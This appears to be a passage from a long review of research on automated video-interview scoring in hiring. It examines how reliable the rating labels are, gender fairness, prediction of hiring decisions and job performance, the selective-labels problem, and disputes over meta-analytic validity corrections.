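A model can introduce an average gap between groups even if the labels have none. For *Bias and Fairness in Multimodal Machine Learning* (2021), Booth, Hickman and colleagues collected mock interviews for a generic team-leader role from 733 people, mostly undergraduates. Research assistants with one to two hours' training rated how hireable each person was, and their averaged ratings had a reliability of 0.67. The researchers then selected 262 men and 262 women so that the two groups' average ratings were nearly equal. Choosing the top 10% by human rating would have selected men and women at the same rate.

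| Features the model used | Correlation with the human ratings | Ratio of selection rates, top 10% | Correlation for women minus correlation for men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.04 |
| Voice | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.07 |
| Face and movement | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| All three | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.09 |

The third column divides the lower selection rate by the higher one, regardless of which sex has the lower rate. A common American rule of thumb requires at least 0.8. Because the lower rate always goes on top, chance alone pushes the ratio below 1. If 52 of these 524 people were picked at random, the ratio would average about 0.82. So the 0.87 and the 0.76 are unremarkable, but the 0.52 for face and movement is far below what chance would normally produce. Those features also added almost nothing to accuracy, so there is little reason to use them.

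When Booth and colleagues removed the features that best revealed gender, the combined model's correlation fell from 0.46 to 0.38, the ratio rose to 0.87, and the accuracy gap between men and women disappeared. This protects against one known group difference, but it would not remove raters' shared preference for, say, confident speakers unless confidence was correlated with gender.

### Do trained or professional raters make better labels?

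The obvious test is to have crowd workers, trained raters and professional recruiters rate the same interviews, and then see how the interviewees do at work. Few studies come close. The MIT counsellors and crowd workers rated the same interviews, but Naim and colleagues used the counsellors' ratings only to choose the crowd workers. The next best test is to compare how well raters agree in different studies. The table does this with rough figures calculated from published ones.

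| Who rated | Ratings per recording | Agreement between two raters | Reliability of the average | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, MIT interviews | 9 | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Experienced raters, no training for the task | 5 | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Research assistants, 1–2 hours' training | 3 or more, usually 4 | about 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Assessors with checklists, role-plays | 3 or 4 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.83 |

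The candidates, questions and exact statistics differ, so small gaps aren't meaningful. The trained raters don't agree much more than the crowd, and an employer could cheaply make up the difference by hiring more crowd workers. Any advantage of training probably lies in what the raters agree about, which agreement figures don't measure.

*AVI-Personality* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison, though it used two kinds of expert and no crowd raters. The researchers recorded 646 people applying for a fictitious management traineeship. At least three personality psychologists, each with nine hours of training, rated each person's character, and at least two of five professional recruiters rated four competencies and overall interview performance. The psychologists' reliability ranged from 0.53 to 0.82. The recruiters' reliability for interview performance was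 0.38, or 0.58 after adjusting for differences in how strictly they marked. Not every recruiter rated every candidate, so a candidate could score lower just because both of their recruiters were strict. If a developer trained on raw averages, the labels would include those differences in strictness.

Professional experience didn't guarantee agreement, though these recruiters averaged only 2.2 years of it, and "interview performance" is vaguer than extraversion. Their ratings of four competencies together accounted for 87% of the variation in their ratings of overall performance. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the competency ratings are valid, but it could equally mean that each recruiter formed one general impression and based all five ratings on it.

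*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared crowd workers' ratings with experts' on 21 aspects of empathy across four sets of conversations. The median agreement between the two groups was 0.33, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The crowd also gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 aspects. General leniency would do little harm to a ranking of job candidates, because it would raise everyone's score alike. But the researchers suggest that the workers rated what a speaker seemed to intend instead of what the speaker expressed. If crowds rating interviews do the same, they would all overrate a well-meaning but empty answer, and adding more workers wouldn't help.

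### Asking the interviewees instead

A developer could avoid raters by using the interviewees' own answers to a personality questionnaire as labels. Such questionnaires are reliable in one sense, internal consistency, which ranged from 0.84 to 0.90 across traits in Zhang's study. That would put the ceiling above 0.9, but models fall far below it.

In *Beyond traditional interviews* (2024), a study listed by Tilburg University, 710 people answered eight questions in a mock video interview designed to bring out extraversion and conscientiousness. Models trained on their words, faces and voices explained 32% of the variation in observers' ratings of the two traits (a correlation of about 0.57), but only 12% of the variation in the interviewees' self-descriptions (about 0.35). For ratings of interview performance, they explained 44% (about 0.66).

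The gap fits the one in Hickman's personality study from the first section. Observers and software have only the recording, whereas interviewees describing themselves draw on years of unrecorded behaviour and also flatter themselves somewhat. In Zhang's study, psychologists' ratings and self-descriptions of the same trait correlated at only 0.22 to 0.42, even when the interview question was written to bring out that trait. The psychologists' ratings also explained 18% to 27% of the variation in the recruiters' marks, against 3% to 11% for the self-descriptions. But the psychologists and recruiters had watched the same recordings, so any error they shared would also raise the 18% to 27% figure.

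Observers' ratings were the easier labels to reproduce, but the Tilburg researchers also found that scores built on them were only somewhat stable when people were tested again within seven months, and less stable than personnel selection requires. Their models often exaggerated the gender differences in the labels, in women's favour.

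## Do the scores predict who gets hired?

Every label so far has been somebody's opinion of a recording. A hiring decision seems a tougher standard because it commits the employer to a person and a salary, but it can only test the scores if the people deciding can't see them. A recruiter who sees the scores and trusts the software will favour the people it ranks highly, so the correlation will partly measure that trust.

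### Three companies, 341 applicants

*Grading video interviews with fairness considerations* (Singhania, Unnam and Aggarwal, 2020) met this condition at three companies in India and China that were recruiting for a product engineering role. All three researchers worked at Aspiring Minds, an assessment firm in the SHL group. Their software scores positive emotion, confidence and engagement from applicants' faces and the sound of their voices, so their words don't affect these scores. Thirty-one raters with backgrounds in recruiting, soft-skills training or organisational psychology provided the labels. For candidates not in the training data, the scores correlated 0.65 to 0.68 with the raters' average.

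At each company, every applicant recorded an interview and the software scored it. Staff at companies A and B then held separate interviews with all the applicants and hired some of them. Company C's staff instead watched the recordings and marked each applicant as someone who could, might or could not be hired. Company C's outcome is therefore another human rating of the same video, so it belongs with the evidence on convergent validity.

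| Company and outcome | Applicants | Positive emotion | Confidence | Engagement | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: hired or not | 59 | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| B: hired or not | 226 | 0.12 (not significant) | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| C: staff rating of the video | 56 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.56 |

The other seven single-score correlations are significant at the 5% level, meaning that chance alone would produce a correlation so far from zero less than one time in twenty. Singhania and colleagues write that only one correlation is not significant, but their table shows two. Company B's 0.12 would be significant in a more lenient test that looks only for positive correlations, which may explain the error.

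These estimates are imprecise because the samples are small. The 95% range for engagement is about 0.14 to 0.58 at company A and 0.11 to 0.36 at company B, so the two companies may not differ at all. A study with 59 applicants has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the true value is about 0.36 or more. With 226 applicants, 0.19 is enough. Company A's result for positive emotion is compatible with no relation and with a correlation as high as 0.35.

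The combined correlations are also too high, because the researchers tested the weights on the same people they had fitted them to. With 59 people, three meaningless scores would typically reach a combined correlation of around 0.2. The standard adjustment lowers company A's figure to about 0.34 and company B's to about 0.27.

Still, at two employers, confidence and engagement scores were modestly related to interviewers' decisions. This is real evidence because the interviewers never saw the scores and met the applicants in a separate interview. Part of the relation may arise because the interviewers and the 31 raters both like lively speakers. Singhania and colleagues said they planned to test the scores against job performance.

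### Learning from recruiters' decisions

*HireNet* (Hemamou, Felhi and colleagues, 2019) used recruiters' decisions as training labels. The data came from EASYRECRUE, a French company that runs asynchronous video interviews, and covered 7,938 candidates for 475 sales positions. Earlier collections were much smaller. The mock-interview collections that the researchers list had at most 260 people, and the only earlier collection from a real vacancy had 36.

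The "hirable" label in EASYRECRUE's data reflects recruiters' opinions of candidates, and the data don't record who finally got the job. Recruiters could like, dislike or shortlist a candidate, and the researchers counted anyone liked or shortlisted as "hirable" and everyone else as "not hirable". When several recruiters disagreed, the majority decided, and a tie counted as hirable. About 45% of candidates were labelled hirable.

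HireNet is a neural network that processes each answer in order, as a sequence of words or half-second snapshots of the face. It gives more weight to the moments that help most in predicting the label, then weights and combines the answers in the same way. The text of the question and the job title influence the weights, so the same phrase can count for more in one interview than in another.

The researchers measured the model's accuracy on 10% of the candidates with F1, which combines precision and recall. Of the candidates the model labelled hirable, precision is the share whom recruiters had liked or shortlisted. Recall is the share of liked or shortlisted candidates whom the model labelled hirable.

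F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| The most common decision for that vacancy | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| HireNet, words only | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| HireNet, words, voice and face | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Calling every candidate hirable (calculated) | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.62 |

The best version of HireNet had an F1 score of 0.645, against 0.571 for the vacancy rule. But F1 favors methods that label many people hirable, and the last row shows that labeling everyone hirable scores 0.62. Measured by accuracy, HireNet classified about 63% of candidates correctly and the vacancy rule about 61%. So most of what the model could predict was how readily recruiters said yes for a given vacancy, and the interviews added little. Modern language models would process the answers much better than this 2019 system, but they would still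 be learning to predict what recruiters clicked.

The most heavily weighted words included the names of banks and insurers, such as Natixis and Aviva, and trade terms such as "mortgage" and "brokerage". These words may indicate useful experience, but they may also show that recruiters like people from firms they have heard of. The label doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

### Software that interviews but does not score

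*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) is a much larger study of real hiring, but it tested automated interviews rather than automated scores. It was conducted with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that fills entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines for large American and European companies. (After the study, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post there.) Between March and June 2025, the firm received 70,884 applications and randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible ones to three groups. A voice program called Anna AI interviewed 40,103 applicants, human recruiters interviewed 13,557, and the remaining 13,396 could choose between the two. Of those given the choice, 78% chose the AI.

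Anna and the recruiters followed the same guide of up to 14 topics, from commuting to career goals. Applicants then took a 30-minute test of English and reasoning. In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test, rated the interview from 1 to 3 and decided whether to make an offer. Anna told applicants this at the start of the call.

| Outcome, as a share of all applicants in the group | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
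|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after one month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

These are relative gains of 12% in offers, 18% in starts and 17% in one-month retention, and they are very unlikely to be due to chance. They occurred even though 5% of AI interviews ended because the applicant refused to talk to a machine, and 7% had technical failures.

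The retention gain comes entirely from the earlier steps. In both groups, 82% of the people who started the job were still there a month later (the third row divided by the second). The AI group had more offers, and a larger share of those who accepted an offer started the job (73% against 69%). Chicago Booth Review's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, from March 2026, reports 6% better retention among people who accepted an offer and started. In the 2025 paper, that figure covers everyone who accepted, including those who never started.

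Newer results follow the hires for longer. In Chicago Booth Review's *AI Job Interviews Lead to Better Outcomes* (13 November 2026), Jabarian says that the retention advantage lasts up to four months and that the two groups of hires were equally productive. The revised paper, Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2026), also reports no decline in productivity. Jabarian also says that 40% of leavers in both groups left voluntarily, but the 2025 paper gives about 59% voluntary and 41% involuntary, so the two figures may have been swapped.

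Recruiters did all the rating and deciding, so the experiment provides no evidence for or against automated interview scores. A vendor of scoring software can't cite the 12% as proof that its scores work. The experiment is still relevant to scoring in other ways.

Among applicants interviewed by a human, the recruiter's own rating explained 18% of the variation in offers, a correlation of about 0.42. The same recruiter held the interview, gave the rating and made the decision. Software that copied those ratings perfectly would have the same correlation with offers. Adding test scores, the applicant's background, the job posting and the recruiter's identity raised the explained share to only 24%, in a smaller group with complete data.

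Whether a person or an AI conducts the interview also affects what there is to score. AI interviews covered a median of nine topics and human interviews five, partly because recruiters often stopped early when an applicant lived too far away or failed some other requirement. A model trained on transcripts from one kind of interview might score the other kind badly.

Recruiters also shifted their standards. They gave AI-interviewed applicants higher ratings, mostly 2 where they might have given 1, and then relied less on those ratings and more on the language test. They knew who had held each interview, and they reviewed human interviews only if they had conducted them. In the AI group, therefore, a machine asked the questions and the recruiter judging the answers had not been in the conversation. Some of the extra offers may come from that second difference. If recruiters had only become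 more lenient, the extra hires would probably have left sooner, and the equal 82% suggests that they didn't. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, cautions that the experiment covers one provider, one labour market and one family of jobs.

### What a hiring decision measures

Even a perfect record of who got hired mixes the applicant's quality with the employer's circumstances. The number of vacancies is the easiest to work out. Suppose an interviewer ranks all the applicants and hires the top share p, and an automated score correlates ρ with the interviewer's ranking. If both follow a bell curve, the score's correlation with the yes-or-no decision is

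r = ρ × φ(z) / √(p(1 − p))

where z is the cut-off that a share p of applicants exceed and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at that point. With ρ = 0.5, the correlation is 0.40 if the employer hires half the applicants, 0.29 if it hires one in ten and 0.17 if it hires one in fifty. The applicants, the interview and the software are identical in all three cases.

This makes the results from the three companies harder to compare, because Singhania and colleagues don't report how many people each company hired. If company A hired half its applicants and company B hired one in twenty, their engagement correlations of 0.38 and 0.24 would both imply an underlying correlation of about 0.5 with the interviewers' rankings.

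Rival candidates matter for the same reason. Ruth, the invented claims handler, was hired in a month when the insurer had twelve vacancies. With one vacancy and a stronger rival, the same interview would have led to a rejection. A model trained on such records would have to learn to predict opposite outcomes from the same words.

Hiring also depended on pay and location. When recruiters at PSG rated an interview, they considered whether the applicant's salary expectations fitted the wage on offer, along with experience, English and the risk of leaving early. An applicant who wanted more money might still have been the best at handling calls. Even a suitable applicant got an offer only if a client had an opening that matched their location and qualifications.

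Whether someone is hired also depends on the applicant. In the human-interview group, 94% of those with an offer accepted it, but only 69% of those who accepted started work, which also required passing the client's checks. "Hired" could therefore mean offered, accepted or started, and some people would count as hired under one definition but not another.

Some applicants drop out before anyone can score them. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, advertised real programming, web design and content jobs in the United States and randomly varied the next step for 3,296 applicants. 85% completed the step when it was clicking a link to confirm their interest, 68% when it was a live online interview, and 40% when it was recording an asynchronous interview. Strong applicants dropped out too. Among those with CV scores in the top quarter, 89% clicked the link and 40%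 recorded the interview. An employer's records don't distinguish these people from rejected applicants unless somebody marks them as withdrawn.

Avery's team had four professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool score the same 1,019 interviews. (The team doesn't name the vendor, but its description of the tool closely matches HireVue's method.) The recruiters' scores and the tool's correlated at 0.43, well below the 0.69 that HireVue reports for its own trained raters. The recruiters' average scores drifted up over the working day, although they received the interviews in random order. Men made up 63% of the candidates the recruiters scored in the top tenth, and 42% of those the tool did. An employer's record of past decisions reflects such habits, and a model that predicts those decisions well will reproduce them.

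### The applicants nobody observes

An employer who distrusts its old decisions could check the scores against how the hires turned out. But it sees performance only for the people it hired. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, because past decisions select which cases have a label at all. For applicants with a given score, if the employer hired a share h of them,

average performance = h × (average of those hired) + (1 − h) × (average of those rejected)

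and nobody knows the last average. Say the insurer hired 30% of the applicants with a certain score, and their work earned 65 marks out of 100 on average. The rejected 70% could have averaged anything from 0 to 100, so the average for everyone with that score lies somewhere between 19.5 and 89.5. Statistical corrections can narrow this, but they rely on assumptions about the people who were turned away.

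The next table uses ten invented applicants to Ruth's insurer to show the problem. The software that scored them was trained on the insurer's past decisions. The insurer hired four, and the performance marks for the other six are the ones they would have earned if hired.

| Applicant | Insurer's decision | Software's score | Performance mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Hired | 92 | 70 |
| B | Hired | 88 | 64 |
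| C | Hired | 81 | 58 |
| D | Hired | 64 | 61 |
| E | Rejected | 69 | 45 (never observed) |
| F | Rejected | 55 | 88 (never observed) |
| G | Rejected | 41 | 40 (never observed) |
| H | Rejected | 38 | 81 (never observed) |
| I | Rejected | 25 | 35 (never observed) |
| J | Rejected | 17 | 30 (never observed) |

The software's top four are A, B, C and E, which matches the insurer's decision for eight of the ten applicants. The hired applicant has the higher score in 23 of the 24 possible pairs of a hired and a rejected applicant, which gives a high AUC of 0.96. But the software's four would average 59 marks, while the best four (F, H, A and B) would average 76.

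F had never worked in insurance, so her answers contained none of the company names and trade terms that count in a model like HireNet. H wanted a higher salary than the insurer would pay. The insurer can't discover either mistake from its records. If it checks the scores against the work of its four hires, it will find A first and B second on both, and conclude that the software works. If it then lets the software choose next year's interviewees, people like F will no longer reach a recruiter, and the new records will contain even fewer cases that could reveal the error.

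Avery and colleagues partly got around this by following applicants regardless of who hired them. About a year after the applications, they looked up the LinkedIn profiles of roughly 80% of them and recorded whether each person had a new job or role, which 44% did. Applicants whose AI score was one standard deviation higher were 7.2 percentage points more likely to have one. (The paper's text gives 9.5, but its table has 7.2.) The same difference in recruiters' scores was associated with a 3.9-point increase. With both scores in the same model, the increase was 6.8 points for the AI's score and 0.9 for the recruiters'.

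The abstract says that the AI predicts later employment "substantially better" than recruiters, but the gap between the two scores is statistically significant at the 10% level and not at the 5% level. Both scores were also weak predictors. The AI score alone explained 2% of the variation in who found a new job, a correlation of about 0.14, and the recruiters' scores explained 0.6%. An applicant who stayed in a good job counted as a failure, and only people who had completed the recorded interview had a score. Finding a new job also still depends on employers' hiring decisions. Using many employers averages out one recruiter's taste or one month's vacancies, but not the preferences that employers share.

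## Do the scores predict how well people do the job?

Few researchers have compared automated scores with how well people do the job, which can't be judged from a hiring decision or a new job alone. An employer who has only a vendor's figures on how closely the software agrees with trained raters might reason that, since the raters' marks predict performance and the software's scores match those marks, the software's scores predict performance too.

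HireVue's scores correlated 0.66 with its trained raters' marks in one large study, and the marks people give in structured interviews correlate about 0.32 with job performance. So on average, the scores tend to agree with human ratings and human ratings predict performance, but it doesn't follow that the scores predict performance.

### Two correlations don't fix the third

Put the score S, the rating R and job performance Y on the same standard scale, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Call the correlation between score and rating a, and the correlation between rating and performance b. Then

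S = aR + √(1 − a²) × u

Y = bR + √(1 − b²) × v

Here u is the part of the score that the rating doesn't account for, and v is the part of performance that the rating doesn't account for. Neither has any correlation with R, so the correlation between score and performance is

corr(S, Y) = ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) × corr(u, v)

With a = 0.66 and b = 0.32, this comes to 0.21 + 0.71 × corr(u, v). The vendor's agreement figure gives no information about corr(u, v), which can be anything from −1 to 1, so the correlation between score and performance can be anywhere from −0.50 to 0.92. It is 0.21 only if the score adds no information about performance beyond the ratings.

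That condition can fail in either direction. If the software gives more credit for long answers than the raters did, and the claims handlers who talk at length also take longer over each file, then u and v are negatively related and the true figure is below 0.21. If the software has averaged out the raters' random errors, then u and v are positively related and the true figure is above 0.21. If score and performance are connected only through the raters' shared opinion, the earlier rule for noisy labels gives 0.32, as good as the human ratings, because the ratings' reliability at HireVue was also 0.66.

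A negative correlation between the scores and job performance is very unlikely in practice, because the software's errors would have to favor bad workers. But better agreement with raters can't rule it out. The formula guarantees a positive correlation only when a² + b² is more than 1. With b at 0.32, a would have to be about 0.95, which is above the ceiling of about 0.81 for ratings as reliable as HireVue's. Ruling out a negative correlation therefore requires measuring job performance.

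### Five employers

*Psychometric properties of automated video interview competency assessments*, by Joshua Liff, three other HireVue staff and a co-author at Utah State University, describes a scoring model for each of 15 competencies, such as adaptability, composure and willingness to learn. The researchers built the models from recordings of real applicants in the United States, mostly for entry-level jobs. They had between 1,400 and 2,800 answers for most competencies, but nearly 30,000 for communication, because the raters marked it on every answer.

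HireVue hired 30 raters with little experience of rating interviews. They had an introductory session of up to two hours, then a session of 60 to 90 minutes on each competency, where they marked about five sample answers and discussed their marks. The rating scale described typical behaviour at its low, middle and high points. For example, on adaptability, a novice reacts badly to a change and worries about the extra effort, while an expert treats it as a chance to learn. Raters worked on one competency at a time and moved to a different applicant after each answer, so an applicant's first answer couldn't affect how they marked the second. At least two people, including a man and a woman, marked every answer. Their average marks had a reliability of 0.66, with little variation between competencies.

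The models used only the words in the transcripts. Their scores correlated with the raters' marks at 0.55 for team orientation, 0.74 for compassion and 0.66 on average. The 0.69 that HireVue now quotes comes from a newer set of ratings. When applicants took a second interview covering the same competency, typically a week or two later, their two scores correlated at 0.72 on average. That is well above the 0.50 found in an earlier study of automated personality scores, but some of these applicants were reapplying for the same job and may have been asked the same questions again.

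Liff and colleagues then applied the models at five employers that had records of how people did at work.

| Job | Competencies scored | Performance measure | Design | People | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance sales, call centre | Drive for results | Revenue relative to marketing spend | Predictive | 228 | 0.27 |
| Sports retailer's call centre | Five, including composure and service | Quality mark combining supervisors' evaluations, adherence to standards and customer surveys | Predictive | 165 | 0.23 |
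| Insurance customer service, call centre | Five, including dependability and problem solving | Customer satisfaction survey | Concurrent | 259 | 0.26 |
| Maintenance, large manufacturer | Safety and compliance | Supervisor's rating after 90 days | Predictive | 292 | 0.20 |
| Insurance customer service, call centre | Composure and problem solving | Supervisor's rating after 90 days | Predictive | 180 | 0.23 |

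The average correlation between interview scores and job performance, weighted by the number of people, is 0.24. With 1,124 people, the 95% range is about 0.18 to 0.29, so the relation is unlikely to be due to chance. The differences between employers are no larger than chance would produce.

This is much better evidence than an agreement figure. It also concerns HireVue's standard scores, unlike the custom model's 0.42 for technology sales.

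Four of the study's five authors worked for HireVue, which sells the product, and the paper gives no rule for how they picked these five employers from its customers. Four of the five jobs are in call centres, where speaking clearly is a large part of the work, so scores based on what people say have an advantage. The fifth, a maintenance job, had the lowest correlation, but one job is too few to tell whether that means anything. The study has human ratings only for a separate group of applicants, not for those at the five employers, so it can't show whether trained raters would have predicted performance better from the same answers.

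### How much is 0.24 worth?

By the bell-curve formula from the first section, a person who scores above the median has about a 58% chance of performing above the median. The chance would be 73% at a correlation of 0.66, and it is 60% at 0.32, the figure for structured interviews scored by people.

The benefit is larger when an employer can be choosy. If it hires the top share p of applicants by score, the average hire's performance, in standard deviations above the applicants' average, is

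r × φ(z) / p

with z and φ(z) as in the formula for hiring decisions. Take an employer that hires the top tenth. With r at 0.24, the average hire is 0.42 standard deviations above the applicants' average, which is better than about 66% of the applicants would have been. With r at 0.32, the average hire beats about 71% of them. A buyer who mistook 0.66 for a correlation with performance would expect the average hire to beat 88%.

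A correlation of 0.24 is useful to an employer with thousands of applicants and no time to interview them, but it is a poor reason to reject one particular person.

### The supervisor's mark is noisy too

The figure is below 1 partly because of the performance records. At two of the five employers, the record was a supervisor's answer to a single question with a three-point scale, from not meeting expectations to exceeding them, and another supervisor might have answered differently.

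Studies differ on how closely two supervisors agree when they rate the same person. Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt (1996), in *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings*, put the average agreement at 0.52. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) pooled 132 samples and found an average of 0.65, with 0.57 for managerial jobs and 0.68 for others. It advises against using one average for every job.

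The correction for attenuation works here as it did for interview ratings. For the insurance call centre with supervisor ratings, it raises the correlation from 0.23 to 0.28 if the ratings' reliability is 0.68, or to 0.32 if it is 0.52. For the maintenance workers, it raises the correlation from 0.20 to 0.24 or 0.28 with the same two reliabilities. The corrected correlations are still weak, but they estimate how well the score would predict a rating free of one supervisor's quirks, which is closer to what an employer wants to know.

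The correction doesn't remove errors that raters share. If supervisors and interview raters both favor fluent talkers, the correlation rises even if those people don't do better work. The correction also doesn't help when two measures of performance differ for good reasons, as the views of Ruth's supervisor and customers did.

### How well do people's own interview scores predict?

The 0.32 for human interviewers comes from *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which re-examined decades of pooled studies. It replaces an earlier figure of 0.51, which many textbooks and vendors' brochures still repeat. That figure is based on *The Validity of Employment Interviews* (McDaniel, Whetzel and colleagues, 1994), a pooled analysis of 245 correlations covering 86,311 people.

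In the 36 studies behind that figure, structured interviews had an average correlation of 0.28 with performance ratings. Correcting for noise in the ratings raised it to 0.37. A further correction, for range restriction, raised it to 0.51. Range restriction is another effect of seeing performance only for the people hired. If the employer hired on the interview, those people all interviewed fairly well, their scores are bunched together, and the correlation among them is lower than it would be among all applicants. If U is the spread of scores among applicants divided by the spread among those hired, the correction is

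corrected r = rU / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

With r = 0.37 and U = 1.47, this gives the 0.51.

Sackett and colleagues objected to the 1.47 because it came from only 14 of the 245 studies, those that reported the spread among both applicants and hires, and the earlier researchers had applied it to all the rest. Many of the rest were concurrent studies of employees whom the employer had originally picked by some other method, which hardly narrows the spread of interview scores. If an employer hires the top half of applicants on the interview itself, the spread falls to 60% of its original size, compared with 92% if it hires the top half on something that correlates 0.5 with the interview.

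They therefore dropped the correction for concurrent studies and for sets of studies where they couldn't tell how many were concurrent. They also added a newer pooled analysis, whose researchers had assumed that the employees in concurrent studies were the top 5% of their original applicants, and reduced its estimate for structured interviews from 0.70 to 0.45. Combining the two sets gave 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones, down from 0.51 and 0.38. Without any correction, the figures are 0.32 and 0.13. Structured interviews still ranked first among the selection methods compared because the estimates for the others fell too, with cognitive ability tests dropping from 0.51 to 0.31.

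Validity varies widely around these averages. By the same estimates, structured interviews have a validity below 0.18 in about one setting in ten. In *Structured interviews*, Huffcutt and Murphy were pleased to see their favoured method ranked first but argued for looking beyond its average validity. In a follow-up article, Sackett's group also urged employers to consider the spread.

Other researchers think the revision went too far. *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023) challenged the decision to leave concurrent studies uncorrected. *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* goes further, arguing that the vast majority of concurrent results need a correction. Sackett's group replied in *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis* (2023) that they favour correcting whenever the necessary information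 exists, but that published studies often omit how the employees were first hired, and that the conditions for severe bunching are uncommon. *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"* (Bobko, Roth and colleagues, 2025) still calls the new ranking "flawed and misleading", partly because a method can look weaker than another just from having more range restriction in its studies. By contrast, Schoen's *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions* (2023) objects to the corrections themselves, calling any use of corrected validities in selection "a dubious practice".

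Most of this dispute depends on how thousands of employees in old studies got their jobs, which nobody recorded, so it is unlikely to be settled. The uncorrected average is less controversial, and newer work gives a similar number. *Evaluating interview criterion-related validity for distinct constructs* (Wingate, Bourdage and Steel, 2025) pooled results from over 30,000 people. Interviews explained about 9% of the variation in performance, a correlation of 0.30, according to Recruiting News Network's *Are job interviews failing us* (2024).

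HireVue's 0.24 is uncorrected, so the fair comparison is with the uncorrected 0.32 for human interviewers, not the corrected 0.42 or 0.51. On that comparison, the software seems to predict job performance somewhat less well than people do, but about twice as well as an unstructured interview.

But range restriction probably affected the two figures differently. Four of the five HireVue studies were predictive, while about three quarters of the studies in the newer human analysis were concurrent. At the insurance call centre with supervisor ratings, more than 12,000 people applied and the researchers had performance ratings for 180. The 0.24 would correspond to about 0.38 among all applicants if the employers had hired only from the top half of the scores, but it would stay near 0.24 if they had largely ignored the scores. Liff and colleagues made no correction because they didn't know enough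 about how the employers had used the scores, which seems right. Without a correction, the gap between 0.24 and 0.32 is weak evidence that people score interviews better than the software does.

Human ratings of recorded interviews might also differ from ratings of live ones, which make up much of the older evidence, but the recording itself is unlikely to cause any shortfall in predicting job performance. *Applicants' storytelling in behavioral interviews* (Germanier, 2025), a doctoral thesis at the University of Neuchâtel, found that asynchronous video interviews predicted job performance as well as face-to-face ones.

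### The same answers, scored by people and by software

A better comparison needs human marks, software scores and performance records for the same people. Amazon has made such a comparison for a spoken exercise that resembles a recorded interview. In *Developing and Validating Automated Scoring for an Audio Constructed Response Simulation*, Liu, McNeney and colleagues invited 9,940 recent professional hires and interns in the United States, and 3,174 took part. Participants worked through five connected office scenes, in which they dealt with colleagues and solved problems, and recorded what they would say. Their answers averaged 43 seconds.

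The 40 raters, all trained in industrial psychology, spent four weeks calibrating their marks against examples that Amazon's own experts had scored. Even so, agreement between two raters was only 0.21 to 0.29 on any one skill. The paper reports a reliability of 0.91 to 0.94 for the averaged marks, but the usual formula gives those values for an average over all 40 raters, and no participant had more than six. For five or six raters, the same formula gives about 0.57 to 0.71. The software is a language model that Amazon trained on transcripts to reproduce the averaged marks. On answers it hadn't seen, its scores correlated 0.66 to 0.74 with those marks, which is close to the highest agreement it could have reached.

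Managers then rated the participants' work overall and on the interpersonal and decision-making behaviour that the exercise was meant to bring out. Amazon had performance ratings for 290 of the people whose answers it had held back from training.

| What was scored | Overall performance, human marks | Overall performance, software | Related behaviour, human marks | Related behaviour, software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
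| Oral communication | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Assertive communication | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Cooperation and coordination | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Active listening | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Decision making | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Average of all seven skills | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Number of words spoken | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The software predicted managers' ratings about as well as the psychologists did, and neither predicted them well. A correlation of 0.12 among 290 people has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0 to 0.23. The number of words people spoke had no relation to their performance, so the software's limited success didn't come from rewarding people who talked more.

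Amazon's participants had already passed the company's tests and structured interviews, so they probably varied less than its applicants did. After correcting for this and for noise in the managers' ratings, Liu and colleagues put the validity of the software's scores at 0.17 to 0.25. Among 135 people in one job, adding the scores to the assessments the company already used raised the explained share of variation in performance from 2.4% to 5.2%, a gain at the edge of statistical significance. Liu and colleagues concede that the uncorrected validity was "lower than desired", and suggest that the exercise may have covered too few skills.

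Amazon measured all three correlations, so its data can be used to check the chain argument. The software's average score correlated about 0.79 with the human average, and the human average correlated 0.13 with overall performance. Multiplying these predicts a correlation of 0.10 between the software's score and performance, and the actual figure was 0.12. In the role-plays with MBA students that Hickman and colleagues studied, the same calculation predicts 0.44, and the actual correlation with instructors' later ratings was 0.47.

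Multiplying the two correlations gives too low a figure for Avery and colleagues' applicants. The recruiters' scores correlated 0.43 with the software's and about 0.08 with finding a new job, so the software's scores should have correlated about 0.03 with finding a new job. The actual correlation was 0.14. One likely reason is that the software at Amazon and in the role-plays had learned from the same raters it was compared with, while Avery's four recruiters had no part in training the software they were compared with. Multiplying the correlations may give a fair first guess for a vendor's score and that vendor's own raters, but only two studies support this, and neither used an ordinary interview.

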